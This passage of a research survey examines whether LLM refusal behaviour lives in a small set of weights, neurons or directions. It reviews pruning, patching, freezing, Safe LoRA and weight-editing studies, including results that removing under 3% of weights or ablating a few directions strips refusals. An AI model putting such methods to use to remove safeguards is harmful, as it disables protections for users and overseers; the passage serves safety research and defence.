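In patching, researchers run a safer model and a less safe one on the same text, and replace some of the less safe model's activations with the safer model's. If the less safe model's answers become safe, the copied activations were sufficient to restore safe behaviour.

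Neither result implies the other. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains this with two simple circuits, each with two components. The table applies them to refusals.

| | Remove one component | Copy one component into a model that lacks both |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal needs both components | Refusals stop | No effect |
| Either component can trigger a refusal | No effect | Refusals return |

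Real models have redundancy of the second kind. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components that take over when others fail, and in one experiment these made up for about 70% of the lost effect. A removal test can therefore understate how much a component normally contributes. Patching can overstate a late component's contribution, because an activation copied from a late layer includes the results of everything the safer model computed in earlier layers.

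Both tests need a control in which researchers alter an equally large random part of the model, because any large disturbance changes behaviour. A removal test also needs a measure of general ability, because damage to the model's ability to interpret requests can also stop it from refusing harmful ones. Even with these controls, the results apply only to the kinds of prompts tested, and they don't show that the parts found are the smallest set.

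### Separating safety from general ability

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known removal test in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, using the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat. They gave each weight two scores. The safety score estimates how much the model's loss on refusals of harmful requests would change if the weight were set to zero. The utility score estimates the same change for answers to ordinary instructions. They counted a weight as safety-critical if it ranked high for safety but not for utility.

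The second score, for utility, was essential. When the researchers ignored it and removed the weights with the highest safety scores, the 7-billion-parameter model stopped refusing, but its average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests also fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. That is no better than random guessing, which would score about 0.38 because three of the tests offer two options and three offer four.

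Wei and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it lacked the typical phrases of a refusal, so meaningless text would count too. They note that removing weights needed for general ability can leave a model unable to write grammatically, and such a model may not be complying with harmful requests in any useful sense.

After separating the two scores, the researchers removed less than 3% of the weights. The share of harmful requests that the model failed to refuse rose from zero to over 90%, while accuracy stayed above 0.5. A fall in accuracy from 0.58 to 0.50 would remove about two fifths of the model's margin over random guessing, though the researchers describe the effect on general ability as mild.

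When the researchers removed less than 1% of the weights, the model still refused most plainly worded harmful requests, usually complying with fewer than 30%. When they combined the removal with existing attacks on the model, it complied with nearly all requests, and its accuracy stayed above 0.53.

Wei and colleagues also removed directions, which they call "ranks", from the outputs of each layer. They chose directions that matter for refusals and are perpendicular to those that matter for ordinary answers. Removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 directions, or about 2.5%, greatly weakened refusals. In one case, the model failed to refuse 71% of plain harmful requests while its accuracy stayed at 0.58. This is stronger evidence than the result for single weights, because accuracy on the tests of general ability did not fall. When they did not separate the two kinds of direction, removing only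 the most important one for safety cut accuracy to 0.38, the level of guessing.

### Where safety and general ability overlap

The damage from removing the top safety weights suggests that many of them also support general ability. To measure this overlap, Wei and colleagues took the highest-scoring weights for safety and for general ability, then divided the number in both sets by the number in at least one. The overlap was lower in the MLP matrices than in the attention matrices, and a similar comparison of directions gave the same result. Wei and colleagues infer that safety and general ability are more distinct in the MLP layers.

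They also tried to find the important attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention layer. They trained a simple classifier on each head's activations to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and more than half of the classifiers were over 95% accurate. Yet removing the heads with the best classifiers weakened refusals less than removing the safety-critical weights did, for the same loss of general accuracy. Many places in the model evidently contain information about whether a request is harmful, but the model doesn't need all of them to refuse.

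Another experiment supports the safety scores, but only for the smaller model. Removing the lowest-scoring weights from that model left its general accuracy largely intact and made it slightly more resistant to one kind of attack. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the result depended on the scoring method.

In the same experiment, removing a random 10% of the weights pushed accuracy below 0.5 and noticeably weakened refusals. General damage can therefore weaken refusals too, so the loss of accuracy in the 3% result is harder to dismiss. In that main test, Wei and colleagues compared their selection with those made by other scoring methods, but not with a random selection of the same size, a control that later studies added.

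The 3% figure describes the finished chat model, so it is also weak evidence of how much alignment training changed the weights. Setting a weight to zero deletes its pretrained value along with whatever alignment training added to it. Refusals may depend on some weights that alignment training hardly changed, because those weights carry information the base model already used.

### Freezing the critical weights

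Earlier work had found that fine-tuning a model on even harmless data can weaken its refusals. If refusals depend on a small set of weights, freezing those weights might prevent this. Wei and colleagues tested the idea by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter chat model on three small sets of ordinary instructions, each time freezing the weights with the highest safety scores. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the model no longer refused.

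| Weights frozen | Smallest training set | Middle training set | Largest training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 28.8% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing 9.6% of the weights, more than three times the size of the critical set, made no difference. On the larger training sets, even freezing two thirds of the weights preserved only about 5% of the refusals. The smallest training set was the only one where freezing clearly helped.

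Fine-tuning can change the output of frozen weights by altering an earlier layer, which changes their input. Later layers can also change how they use that output. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism. They did not trace such a pathway in the model, but the results in the table fit this explanation.

The freezing result weakens their proposed explanation that fine-tuning easily removes refusals because so few weights support them. If fine-tuning worked by damaging those weights, freezing them should have preserved the refusals. Having so few critical weights can explain why removing them is effective, but fine-tuning must have done its damage mostly through other weights.

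Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, had more success with freezing. They sorted a model's units into those critical for safety, those critical for general ability, "complex" units that matter for both, and redundant ones. In Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct, only 1.3–1.4% of the units were safety-critical. Freezing these together with complex units reduced the loss of safety in later fine-tuning but did not prevent it. Because complex units were also frozen, the benefit can't be attributed to the safety-critical units alone.

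### Removal tests on newer models

Two later studies repeated the removal test on other models and compared it with removing the same number of randomly chosen rows or columns. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, searched all the weight matrices for rows or columns that strongly affected the model's internal vectors on every harmful request in a sample. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, searched only the attention matrices, excluded rows and columns that also mattered for ordinary requests, and tested English and several other languages.

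The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered or failed to refuse. The first three rows are averages over three test sets. The last two are averages over languages on one test set.

| Model | Study | Unaltered | Random units removed | Safety units removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Zhao and colleagues | 4.2 | 6.0 | 87.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zhao and colleagues | 19.0 | 21.9 | 82.8 |
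| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | Zhao and colleagues | 36.7 | 38.6 | 86.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Zhang and colleagues | 30.2 | 31.5 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Zhang and colleagues | 15.6 | 15.4 | 41.5 |

Removing random units had little effect on any of the models, so the choice of units matters. The basic finding therefore holds for several model families, but it is weaker in the newest model, Qwen3-8B, which still withheld a harmful answer in 59% of cases on this test set and 48% on another.

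The method of judging answers may account for part of that difference. Zhao and colleagues checked the answers for certain phrases, as Wei's group did. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o decide whether an answer fulfilled the harmful request, a stricter test that excludes meaningless text. They also did not search the MLP layers, where other units that support refusals may have remained.

In the three models that Zhao and colleagues tested, removing about 0.5% of the units reduced general ability only slightly. Average accuracy on MMLU and GSM8K fell by 1.1 to 3.0 points, compared with up to 2.2 points for random removal. This is surprising because Zhao and colleagues selected units by their importance for harmful requests alone, and when Wei and colleagues did something similar with individual weights in Llama 2 Chat, they destroyed the model's general ability. The two studies removed different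 components and used different scores, and nobody has tested which difference matters.

Zhao and colleagues then trained only the safety units of three base models, using 50 examples of refusals. For Llama 2 7B, the rate of harmful answers, averaged over direct requests and three kinds of attack, fell from 98.8% to 5.3%. Training a small part of a model can be enough to add refusals, as in the adapter experiments. But this doesn't show that training the safety units works better than training other units, because Zhao and colleagues only compared it with a different training method. In the supervised fine-tuning experiments described earlier, randomly chosen trainable parameters did about as well as carefully chosen ones.

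Researchers also disagree about how much languages share these units. Zhao and colleagues compared five languages and found that the safety units of any two usually overlapped by less than 30%. They concluded that safety doesn't transfer between languages. Zhang and colleagues focused on the units that English shares with each of the other languages, which make up less than 0.3% of the total, and describe them as the core that refusals in those languages depend on.

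Removing only the shared units raised the rate of harmful answers in the other languages by 6 to 12 percentage points. Removing all of a language's safety units raised the rate by 26 to 37 points, averaged across those languages and English. These figures suggest that the shared units support a modest part of the refusals and that the rest depends on units that are not shared, although Zhang and colleagues call the two effects comparable.

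### Copying activations from a safer model

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, used patching to test whether a set of units is enough to produce safe answers, which removing units can't show. They trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B with SFT on conversations, then with DPO on preferences for harmless answers. They looked for the MLP neurons (the intermediate values between the up and down matrices) whose activations differed most between the SFT and DPO models.

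They then let the SFT model write answers. At each token, they ran the DPO model on the same text and copied the activations of the selected neurons into the SFT model. A separate model scored each answer for harm, with lower scores for safer answers.

Chen and colleagues found that copying about 20,000 neurons recovered over 90% of the DPO model's safety. This is 5.7% of the MLP neurons in Llama 2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma. Copying the same number of random neurons from each layer had no effect. When they repeated the training with five random seeds, the selected neurons overlapped by more than 95%.

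The 90% figure can be misleading because the SFT models were already fairly safe on some tests. In Gemma, for example, DPO lowered the harm score on the main test set from −8.2 to −13.6, and patching lowered it to −12.6. Patching therefore reached 93% of DPO's final score but restored only 81% of its improvement. The improvement is the better basis for comparison because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. The table gives the share of DPO's improvement that patching restored, calculated from the published scores.

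| Test set | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails (main test) | 102% | 97% | 81% |
| RedTeam | 104% | 87% | 67% |
| HarmBench | 81% | 82% | 71% |
| JailbreakLLMs | 80% | 74% | 77% |

Patching the neurons therefore restores most of the improvement in all twelve cases, but more than 90% of it in only three. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, a later version of the study, still summarizes the result as about 5% of neurons restoring over 90% of safety across several test sets. Patching the base models instead of the SFT models restored 63–67% of the difference between the base and DPO models on the main test.

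Even so, a few percent of the neurons account for a large effect, and patching hardly changed how well the models predicted ordinary text. But the experiment copied activations, not weights. The DPO model supplied new activations for every token, and these depend on all of its earlier layers. The result therefore doesn't show that the weights of 20,000 neurons would produce safe answers on their own. Copying only those weights from a safer model into a less safe one would test that.

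The training method also limits the result. Chen and colleagues used an adapter that learns one number per MLP neuron and multiplies the neuron's activation by it. These numbers amount to about 0.005% of the parameters of Llama 2 7B. Safety training could therefore change the model only through its MLP neurons. Training all the weights can also change the attention layers, and the researchers acknowledge that they don't know what their method would find in a model trained that way.

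The safety neurons also affect helpfulness. The researchers trained other models to be more helpful and found that largely the same neurons changed. When they copied the activations of the roughly 15,000 neurons in both sets from the helpful model into the safe one, the answers became more helpful and less safe in all three models. Copying in the other direction had the opposite effect. The same neurons can therefore support either behaviour, depending on how active they are. This doesn't contradict the removal tests on Llama 2 Chat, in which researchers deliberately looked for weights that matter only for safety. Whether safety has its own subspace is covered in the next section.

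### Evidence for a more distributed effect

Patching can also show that a small set of neurons is not enough to explain a change in behaviour. In 2024, Andrew Lee and colleagues proposed that DPO makes a model less toxic mainly by dampening a few "toxic neurons", which push its output towards insults and obscenities. Yang, Sondej and colleagues tested this on four models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). In the original model, they set the activations of the 256 neurons whose output vectors pointed most strongly in the direction associated with toxic text to their average values in the DPO model.

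They also sorted the neurons that DPO had shifted away from toxicity into four groups, by their direction and activation before training. Together, these groups contain just over half of all MLP neurons. The table gives the average toxicity of the output, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | All four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
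| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons account for only 2.5–24% of DPO's effect. The rest comes from small shifts in a very large number of neurons. DPO pushed roughly half of the neurons away from toxicity and the other half towards it, and these shifts mostly cancel, leaving a net reduction. Patching only the neurons pushed away from toxicity can therefore reduce it more than DPO did, as in GPT-2 and Mistral.

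These shifts came from very small changes to the weights. The output vector of every MLP neuron had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with its original version. Evidently, many small changes can add up to a large change in behaviour even when no small group of neurons is responsible for it.

This result is compatible with the one for safety neurons. Chen and colleagues copied about 80 times as many neurons and chose those whose activations had changed most, whereas Yang and colleagues chose by the direction of the neurons' output. Avoiding obscene words when continuing a text is also a different behaviour from recognising and refusing a harmful request, so refusals may depend on fewer neurons than low toxicity does.

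### What the percentages count

The word "neuron" has at least three meanings in these studies. Wei and colleagues use it for a single weight. Zhao and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues use it for a row or column of a weight matrix. Chen and colleagues and Yang and colleagues use it for one hidden unit of an MLP layer. Each hidden unit has a row in the gate matrix, a row in the up matrix, and output weights in the down matrix.

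| Study | Unit | Share of units | Test | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Single weight | Under 3% | Removal | Over 90% of harmful requests not refused |
| Wei and colleagues | Direction in a layer's output | About 2.5% | Removal | Similar, with less loss of accuracy |
| Li and Kim | Neuron-level unit | 1.3–1.4% | Removal | Critical for safety but not for general ability |
| Zhao and colleagues | Row or column of any matrix | About 0.5% | Removal | 83–87% of harmful requests not refused |
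| Zhang and colleagues | Row or column of an attention matrix, shared with English | Under 0.3% | Removal | Harmful answers up by 6–12 points |
| Chen and colleagues | Hidden MLP unit | 2.9–5.7% | Patching | 67–104% of DPO's safety gain restored |
| Yang and colleagues | Hidden MLP unit | About 0.05% | Patching | 2.5–24% of DPO's effect on toxicity |

Removing the same percentage of a matrix's weights, rows or directions changes the matrix in different ways. In a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, 3% of the weights and 3% of the rows both amount to 30,000 entries. But removing 30 rows leaves the other 970 untouched, while removing 30,000 scattered weights can affect every row. Removing 3% of the directions changes nearly all of the million entries, and describing that change takes up to 60,000 numbers.

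Converting the units to weights makes some results easier to compare. In Llama 2 7B, 3% of the weights is about 200 million. A hidden MLP unit has 3 × 4,096 = 12,288 weights, so the 20,000 safety neurons have about 246 million, or 3.6% of the model. The 0.5% of rows and columns comes to about 30 million weights. The two larger figures are close, but this doesn't mean the studies found the same thing, because the 3% are weights whose removal stops refusals, while the safety neurons are those whose activations restore safe answers.

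The percentages also depend on which parts of the model the researchers searched. Zhao and colleagues searched all the matrices and found 77% of Llama 2 7B Chat's safety units in the attention layers. Chen and colleagues searched only the MLP layers and Zhang and colleagues only the attention layers, so neither could have found safety units in the other layers.

Refusals probably need both attention and MLP layers. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) points out that an MLP neuron can't compare tokens, so it can't detect by itself which part of a request is harmful. It can only transform and stabilise safety signals already in the residual stream. On this account, attention gathers the information that a request is harmful, and the MLP layers help turn it into a refusal. Damage to either could then stop a model from refusing, and several different small sets of weights could each be necessary.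 If researchers find one such set, the rest of the model may still contribute to refusals.

The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) similarly concludes that localised components are evidence that some refusals are modular, in particular models and under particular attacks, but not that safety as a whole is a filter added to an otherwise unchanged model. Most of the tests above used direct requests for harmful content, with models of up to 13 billion parameters. Counting responses that lack refusal phrases also doesn't measure other safe behaviour, such as giving careful advice, admitting uncertainty or declining only part of a request.

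## Checking whether safety weights can be separated and protected

Fine-tuning a chat model can weaken its refusals even when the new training data contains nothing harmful. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 ordinary instruction examples, and the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 6% to 75%. If refusals depend on a small, separate part of the weights, a developer should be able to prevent this damage by freezing that part, or by undoing any changes a new update makes to it, while still letting the model learn the new task.

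Protecting safety weights while a model learns a new task can work only if those weights are few and separate from the rest. If the weights behind refusals also support ordinary answers, protecting them will make the new task harder to learn. Wei and colleagues froze the safety-critical weights and refusals still mostly disappeared, which already counts against the prediction that protecting such weights preserves refusals. Other ways of choosing which weights to protect might still do better.

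### Whether safety has directions of its own

Many defences assume that the update from base to chat model, or its strongest directions, forms a "safety subspace". Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues tested this assumption in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), using five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They took candidate subspaces from the developer's own chat update and from an update they made by fine-tuning the base model only on safe answers. They then trained the resulting models further on maths problems, harmful answers, or a mixture with 20% harmful answers.

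If the columns of Uₖ are the k strongest output directions of the candidate, the part of each new update ΔW inside the subspace is UₖUₖᵀΔW, and the rest is ΔW − UₖUₖᵀΔW. Harmful training put no more of its energy inside the subspace than maths training did, though it should have if this were a real safety subspace. Both kinds of update had about as much energy there as in a random subspace of the same dimension.

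The part of the update inside the subspace affected behaviour more than an equally large random part, but it affected maths as well as safety. The table shows results for models trained on the mixture, after Ponkshe and colleagues kept only the part of the update inside a subspace with half of all possible directions. Each cell gives GSM8K accuracy, followed by harmfulness, which GPT-4o-mini scored from 1 to 5.

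| Model | Before training | Alignment directions kept | Random directions kept | Full update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47%, 1.55 | 55%, 1.80 | 52%, 1.68 | 60%, 2.16 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61%, 1.47 | 65%, 1.69 | 64%, 1.57 | 73%, 1.99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74%, 1.30 | 75%, 1.60 | 75%, 1.48 | 81%, 1.96 |

In the smallest model, the alignment directions carried more of the maths gain and more of the harm than random directions did. In the 7-billion-parameter model, they carried more of the harm but not more of the maths gain. This is weak evidence of some link with safety, since the difference in harm is only 0.12 on a five-point scale. Removing the alignment directions reduced harmfulness about as fast as removing random directions, but it reduced maths accuracy faster. A defence that filtered out the alignment directions would therefore reduce the model's ability more than filtering out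 random ones, without making it any safer.

Ponkshe and colleagues also measured how much the strongest directions of different updates overlap. If safety has its own directions, alignment and harmful training should share them, because one increases safety and the other reduces it. But in the developers' chat models, the largest overlap was between the maths and harmful updates. Those two updates started from the same model, which may partly explain their overlap. In the models trained on safe answers, the safety update overlapped more with the maths update than with the harmful one, and the starting point can't explain that result.

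These results show that the strongest directions of two particular updates don't separate safety from general learning. That isn't surprising, because both updates also taught a base model to answer questions. Wei and colleagues instead chose directions by comparing refusals with ordinary answers, and could remove them from Llama 2 Chat without lowering its accuracy. Directions specific to safety may therefore exist without being prominent in any update.

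Some designers of defences accept this point. *CSULoRA* (2026), which corrects adapters using the base-to-chat difference, describes its subspace as "only a proxy" that may include other kinds of learning. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses activations, collecting the inputs X that a layer receives on harmful prompts and restricting the weight update ΔW so that ΔWX = 0. This leaves the layer's outputs on those prompts unchanged, but only as long as earlier layers still produce the same inputs.

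### Safe LoRA

The best-known defence of this type is Safe LoRA, which Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, built to repair an adapter after training. For each layer, it works as follows:

1. Subtract the base weights from the chat weights to get the alignment matrix V.
2. Multiply the adapter's update by C = VVᵀ/‖V‖.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between the result and the original update.
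4. If the similarity is below a threshold, replace the update with the result.

Hsu and colleagues compared this with a simple baseline, adding ten examples of safe answers to the training data. The table gives a harmfulness score from 1 to 5, then ability, measured by the MT-Bench score out of 10 or, for summaries, the percentage overlap with reference summaries.

| Model and training data | Plain adapter | Ten safety examples added | Safe LoRA |
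|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat, 100 harmful examples | 4.66, 4.5 | 1.06, 5.7 | 1.06, 6.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, 100 harmful examples | 4.64, 5.9 | 1.11, 5.8 | 1.10, 5.1 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, summaries and 100 harmful examples | 2.63, 50.7 | 1.32, 50.2 | 1.30, 49.8 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, summaries and 100 harmful examples | 1.65, 49.4 | 1.24, 48.9 | 1.27, 49.0 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, 50,000 harmless instructions | 2.25, 5.1 | 2.04, 5.6 | 1.09, 5.6 |

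Ten safety examples worked about as well as Safe LoRA in the first four rows but failed in the last, where they made up a tiny share of the data.

Safe LoRA's success is weaker evidence for a safety subspace than it seems, because multiplying by C is not a true projection. It scales the part of the update along V's i-th singular direction by σᵢ²/‖V‖. These factors add up to ‖V‖, so in a matrix with 4,096 rows they average ‖V‖/4,096. In other models, Qin and colleagues measured chat updates with norms below 200 across all matrices combined. The average factor for a single matrix is therefore probably below 0.05, so "projecting" a layer nearly deletes its update.

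The first row of the table fits this reading. Hsu and colleagues projected every layer there, and the model's scores returned almost exactly to those of the original chat model, 1.06 and 6.3. Discarding the adapter would have had the same effect. They also tried the exact projection, V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, which should instead change nothing when V is square and has full rank, because it then equals the identity. In their test it still lowered harmfulness to 1.18, perhaps because of numerical error in the inverse.

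A fair control would delete the update in the same layers and compare the results. *SafeMERGE* (2025) reports that two different reference models gave mostly identical projections for Qwen 2. This could mean both models captured the same safety directions, or that the choice of directions hardly matters.

Independent tests of Safe LoRA gave mixed results. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) applied it to adapters trained on tasks with checkable answers. On Llama 3.1 8B trained on GSM8K, the safest setting cut harmful answers from 6.9% to 2.5% but lowered accuracy from 68% to 50%. The most accurate setting kept accuracy at 68% and still cut harmful answers to 3.2%. The most accurate setting improved both measures on Qwen3-4B but worsened both on Qwen3-8B trained on science questions, where harmful answers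 rose from 5.7% to 9.7%.

### Freezing weights in new coordinates

In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) tested the prediction more directly. They scored each weight of a safety-tuned Llama 2 7B by how sensitive the loss on refusals was to it, froze the highest-scoring weights, and trained the rest on a new task. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over plain requests and three kinds of jailbreak.

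| Frozen during training | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.8% |
| 10% of weights | 34.0% |
| 30% of weights | 21.4% |
| 50% of weights | 18.4% |
| 10% of coefficients in new coordinates | 14.7% |

The last row is the paper's own method, WSR-Tune. It records a layer's inputs on harmful prompts paired with refusals, finds the main directions U of those inputs, and rewrites the weight matrix W as WU. Each entry of WU, called a coefficient, describes how the layer responds to one of these directions. The method freezes the coefficients that matter most for refusals. If refusals depend on a few input directions that each involve thousands of weights, the coefficients can isolate those directions, while individual weights can't.

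The next table compares the method with plain fine-tuning and with mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data. It lists successful attacks first, then accuracy on the new task, which was MATH for Llama 3.1 and GSM8K for the other models.

| Model | Plain fine-tuning | Safety examples mixed in | WSR-Tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 20.8%, 41.2% | 13.6%, 38.4% | 6.9%, 39.0% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 10.0%, 45.9% | 5.8%, 46.6% | 1.4%, 49.6% |
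| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 9.3%, 12.1% | 6.2%, 14.0% | 5.6%, 13.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.6%, 67.3% | 6.7%, 67.7% | 2.7%, 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.4%, 69.8% | 8.5%, 70.9% | 5.0%, 70.8% |

The benefit is clear for Llama 2 and small for the newer models, which lost little safety in the first place. Only part of the benefit comes from the new coordinates. On Llama 2 7B Chat, freezing the important weights in the ordinary coordinates cut the attack success rate from 20.8% to 9.2%, with an accuracy of 40.4%.

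This is some of the better evidence for useful localisation, especially because freezing just 1% of the coefficients worked as well as freezing 10%. But that similarity also raises doubt about whether the freezing is responsible for the benefit. The usual optimisers adjust each coordinate separately, so training in new coordinates produces a different update even if nothing is frozen. Kim and colleagues' main ablation doesn't include a run that uses the new coordinates without freezing, or one that freezes random coefficients.

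The choice of which weights to freeze also matters, but its effect is hard to interpret. After training with SN-Tune, an earlier method that freezes neurons linked to safety, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered 54% of the attacks, far more than after plain fine-tuning. Freezing neurons alone is unlikely to cause such a large increase. Kim and colleagues used a different learning rate for each method, which may explain the difference.

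### Corrections for adapters and languages

One can also try to repair weights after training instead of protecting them during it. Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026), in *You Snooze, You Lose*, trained a network to translate the weights of an unsafe adapter into those of a safe one. They trained it on pairs of adapters for the same professional field, such as medicine or law, one trained only on the field's data and the other with safety examples mixed in. Someone who downloads an adapter can then use the network to repair it without any training data.

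Across seven base models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families, with up to 72 billion parameters, the translation cut successful attacks from about 70% to 13%. Accuracy on questions from the field fell by 3.7 points on average, compared with 2.8 for adapters trained with safety examples. In a direct comparison, 71% of attacks succeeded against the untreated adapters, 54% after Safe LoRA, 10% after translation and 2% when the training data included safety examples. The simple baseline of adding safety examples therefore still works better wherever they are available. On 14 adapters from a public website, translation lowered the rate of coherent harmful answers only from 49% to 35%.

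The method changes weights throughout the adapter, so it doesn't show that safety is localised. Arazzi and colleagues argue against a single safety direction. For Qwen2.5-7B, they subtracted each unsafe adapter from its safe partner to get a safety correction, then compared the corrections across fields. The average cosine similarity was 0.028, so corrections for different fields, such as medicine and law, were typically almost unrelated.

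That figure needs a noise baseline, because separate training runs can produce nearly unrelated updates even on the same data. Training two pairs of adapters for the same field with different random seeds would show how much of the mismatch comes from the field rather than from the random seed.

Editing selected neurons can also carry refusals from one language to another. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) looked for MLP neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts. They then changed only the weights feeding those neurons, so that harmful prompts in other languages would produce the activations that English ones do. The change ΔW minimises

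‖X(harmful)ΔW − D‖² + γ‖X(harmless)ΔW‖² + λ‖ΔW‖²,

where D is the gap to the English activations. The second term keeps responses to harmless prompts nearly fixed, and the third keeps the change small. A formula gives the best low-rank solution directly, with no training.

The table compares the edit with MPO, which trains the model on preferences in several languages. The table shows the average share of unsafe answers across six languages, then accuracy on school maths in several languages.

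| Model | Unedited | Edited | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.5%, 18.6% | 19.8%, 18.4% | 21.1%, 19.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.5%, 32.8% | 8.2%, 32.8% | 10.3%, 33.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5%, 32.0% | 5.7%, 31.6% | 3.5%, 38.4% |

The edit did better than MPO on the two Llama models and worse on all five Qwen models. It also left large gaps between languages. Llama 3.2 1B still gave unsafe answers to 46% of the Bengali prompts, and its Hebrew results got slightly worse.

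A small edit is evidently enough to improve safety with little loss of ability, but the particular neurons may not be essential. When Liang and colleagues edited neurons chosen by a different method, unsafe answers on Llama 3.2 1B fell to 14.9%, compared with 17.5% for the neurons chosen by their own method. Their ablations don't include a random set, so it's unclear how much of the improvement depends on editing safety neurons and how much would come from a well-fitted edit to any group of neurons.

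### Why harmless training weakens refusals

One explanation is that new training overwrites the weights that refusals need. If so, freezing those weights should help. It did in Kim and colleagues' experiments, though attacks still succeeded 18% of the time with half the weights frozen. Training data whose gradients conflict with safety should also do the most damage. Conflict does make the damage worse, but the damage doesn't depend on it. When Guo and colleagues trained three versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 100 harmless examples chosen for having the least conflict, the attack success rate still rose to 53–55%, compared with 63–83% for random examples.

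The other explanation, which Wei and colleagues suggested after their freezing test, is that the old mechanism survives but the model learns to bypass it. Guo and colleagues propose a version of this in which the model still recognises harmful requests but its last layers no longer turn that recognition into a refusal. They decoded the model's internal vectors into token scores, layer by layer. After harmless fine-tuning, the scores for refusal words still rose towards the output, but the scores for compliant words rose higher. Starting the answer with "I'm sorry" cut the attack success rate from 86% to 35% in one fine-tuned model and from 60% to 2% in another, without changing any weights.

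Two of their other results are weaker than they look. Copying the final layer's activations from the safe model restored 97% of the preference for refusing, but those activations almost completely determine the next token, so nearly any cause of the damage would give that result. Training on ten safety examples also brought successful attacks back to zero, which they take as a sign that the old representations survived. But Zhao and colleagues taught a base model to refuse with 50 examples, so quick learning doesn't prove that anything was left to recover.

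General damage may also contribute. The same 100 examples lowered Llama's MMLU score from 69% to 55%. But in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the attack success rate rose from 7% to 64% while MMLU fell by less than five points, so general damage can't be the whole explanation.

Fine-tuning may stop a model from refusing by overwriting its safety-critical weights, by teaching it a way around them, or both. Copying the original values of those weights back into the fine-tuned model would help show which was the main cause. If refusals returned, it was overwriting, and if they didn't, the model had probably learned a way around the weights.

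Fine-tuning does not always weaken safety. With a rank-32 adapter instead of full fine-tuning, Llama answered only 2% of harmful requests after 100 examples, but 45% after 5,000. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety often fell in the first passes through the data and then recovered, and Qwen3-4B, which started with 27% harmful answers, became safer after training on maths.

### Checks for a localisation claim

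Before claiming that a set of weights holds a model's safety, researchers should repeat the test with random sets of the same size from the same layers. In a freezing experiment, they should also check that the rest of the model moved equally far, because freezing any weights limits the update. Ponkshe and colleagues' random subspaces serve as this kind of control for directions, as random matrices do for measures of rank.

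Researchers who choose weights using requests about some kinds of harm, such as weapons and fraud, should test them on others, such as self-harm and harassment. Weights that matter only for the first group may encode the topics rather than refusal. Arazzi and colleagues did something similar with professional fields, and found that leaving a field out of the translator's training raised the rate of harmful answers in that field by 0.7 to 6.7 points. The test set should also contain harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

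Testing a second model family is essential because Safe LoRA improved both safety and accuracy in one Qwen model but worsened both in another. The second family should get the same settings as the first, or an equal amount of tuning.

The result should also hold under different methods of scoring the weights and the answers. Two ways of ranking weights should select overlapping sets, or at least sets with similar effects when removed. Vishnubhotla and colleagues show that relying on a single judge to score answers can be very misleading. After training on multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-4B appeared to give harmful answers to 49% of harmful requests, but many of its answers were single letters that the judging model had labelled unsafe.

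## Judging the depth of alignment from the size of the update

"Depth" has at least four meanings in this literature, and a model's alignment can be deep in one sense and shallow in another. What a weight measurement can show about the depth of alignment therefore depends on which meaning is used.

### Four meanings of depth

| Kind of depth | Question | Usual test | What a weight measurement can add |
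|---|---|---|---|
| Token depth | How far into an answer does alignment affect the choice of tokens? | Begin the answer with harmful text and see whether the model stops | Almost nothing |
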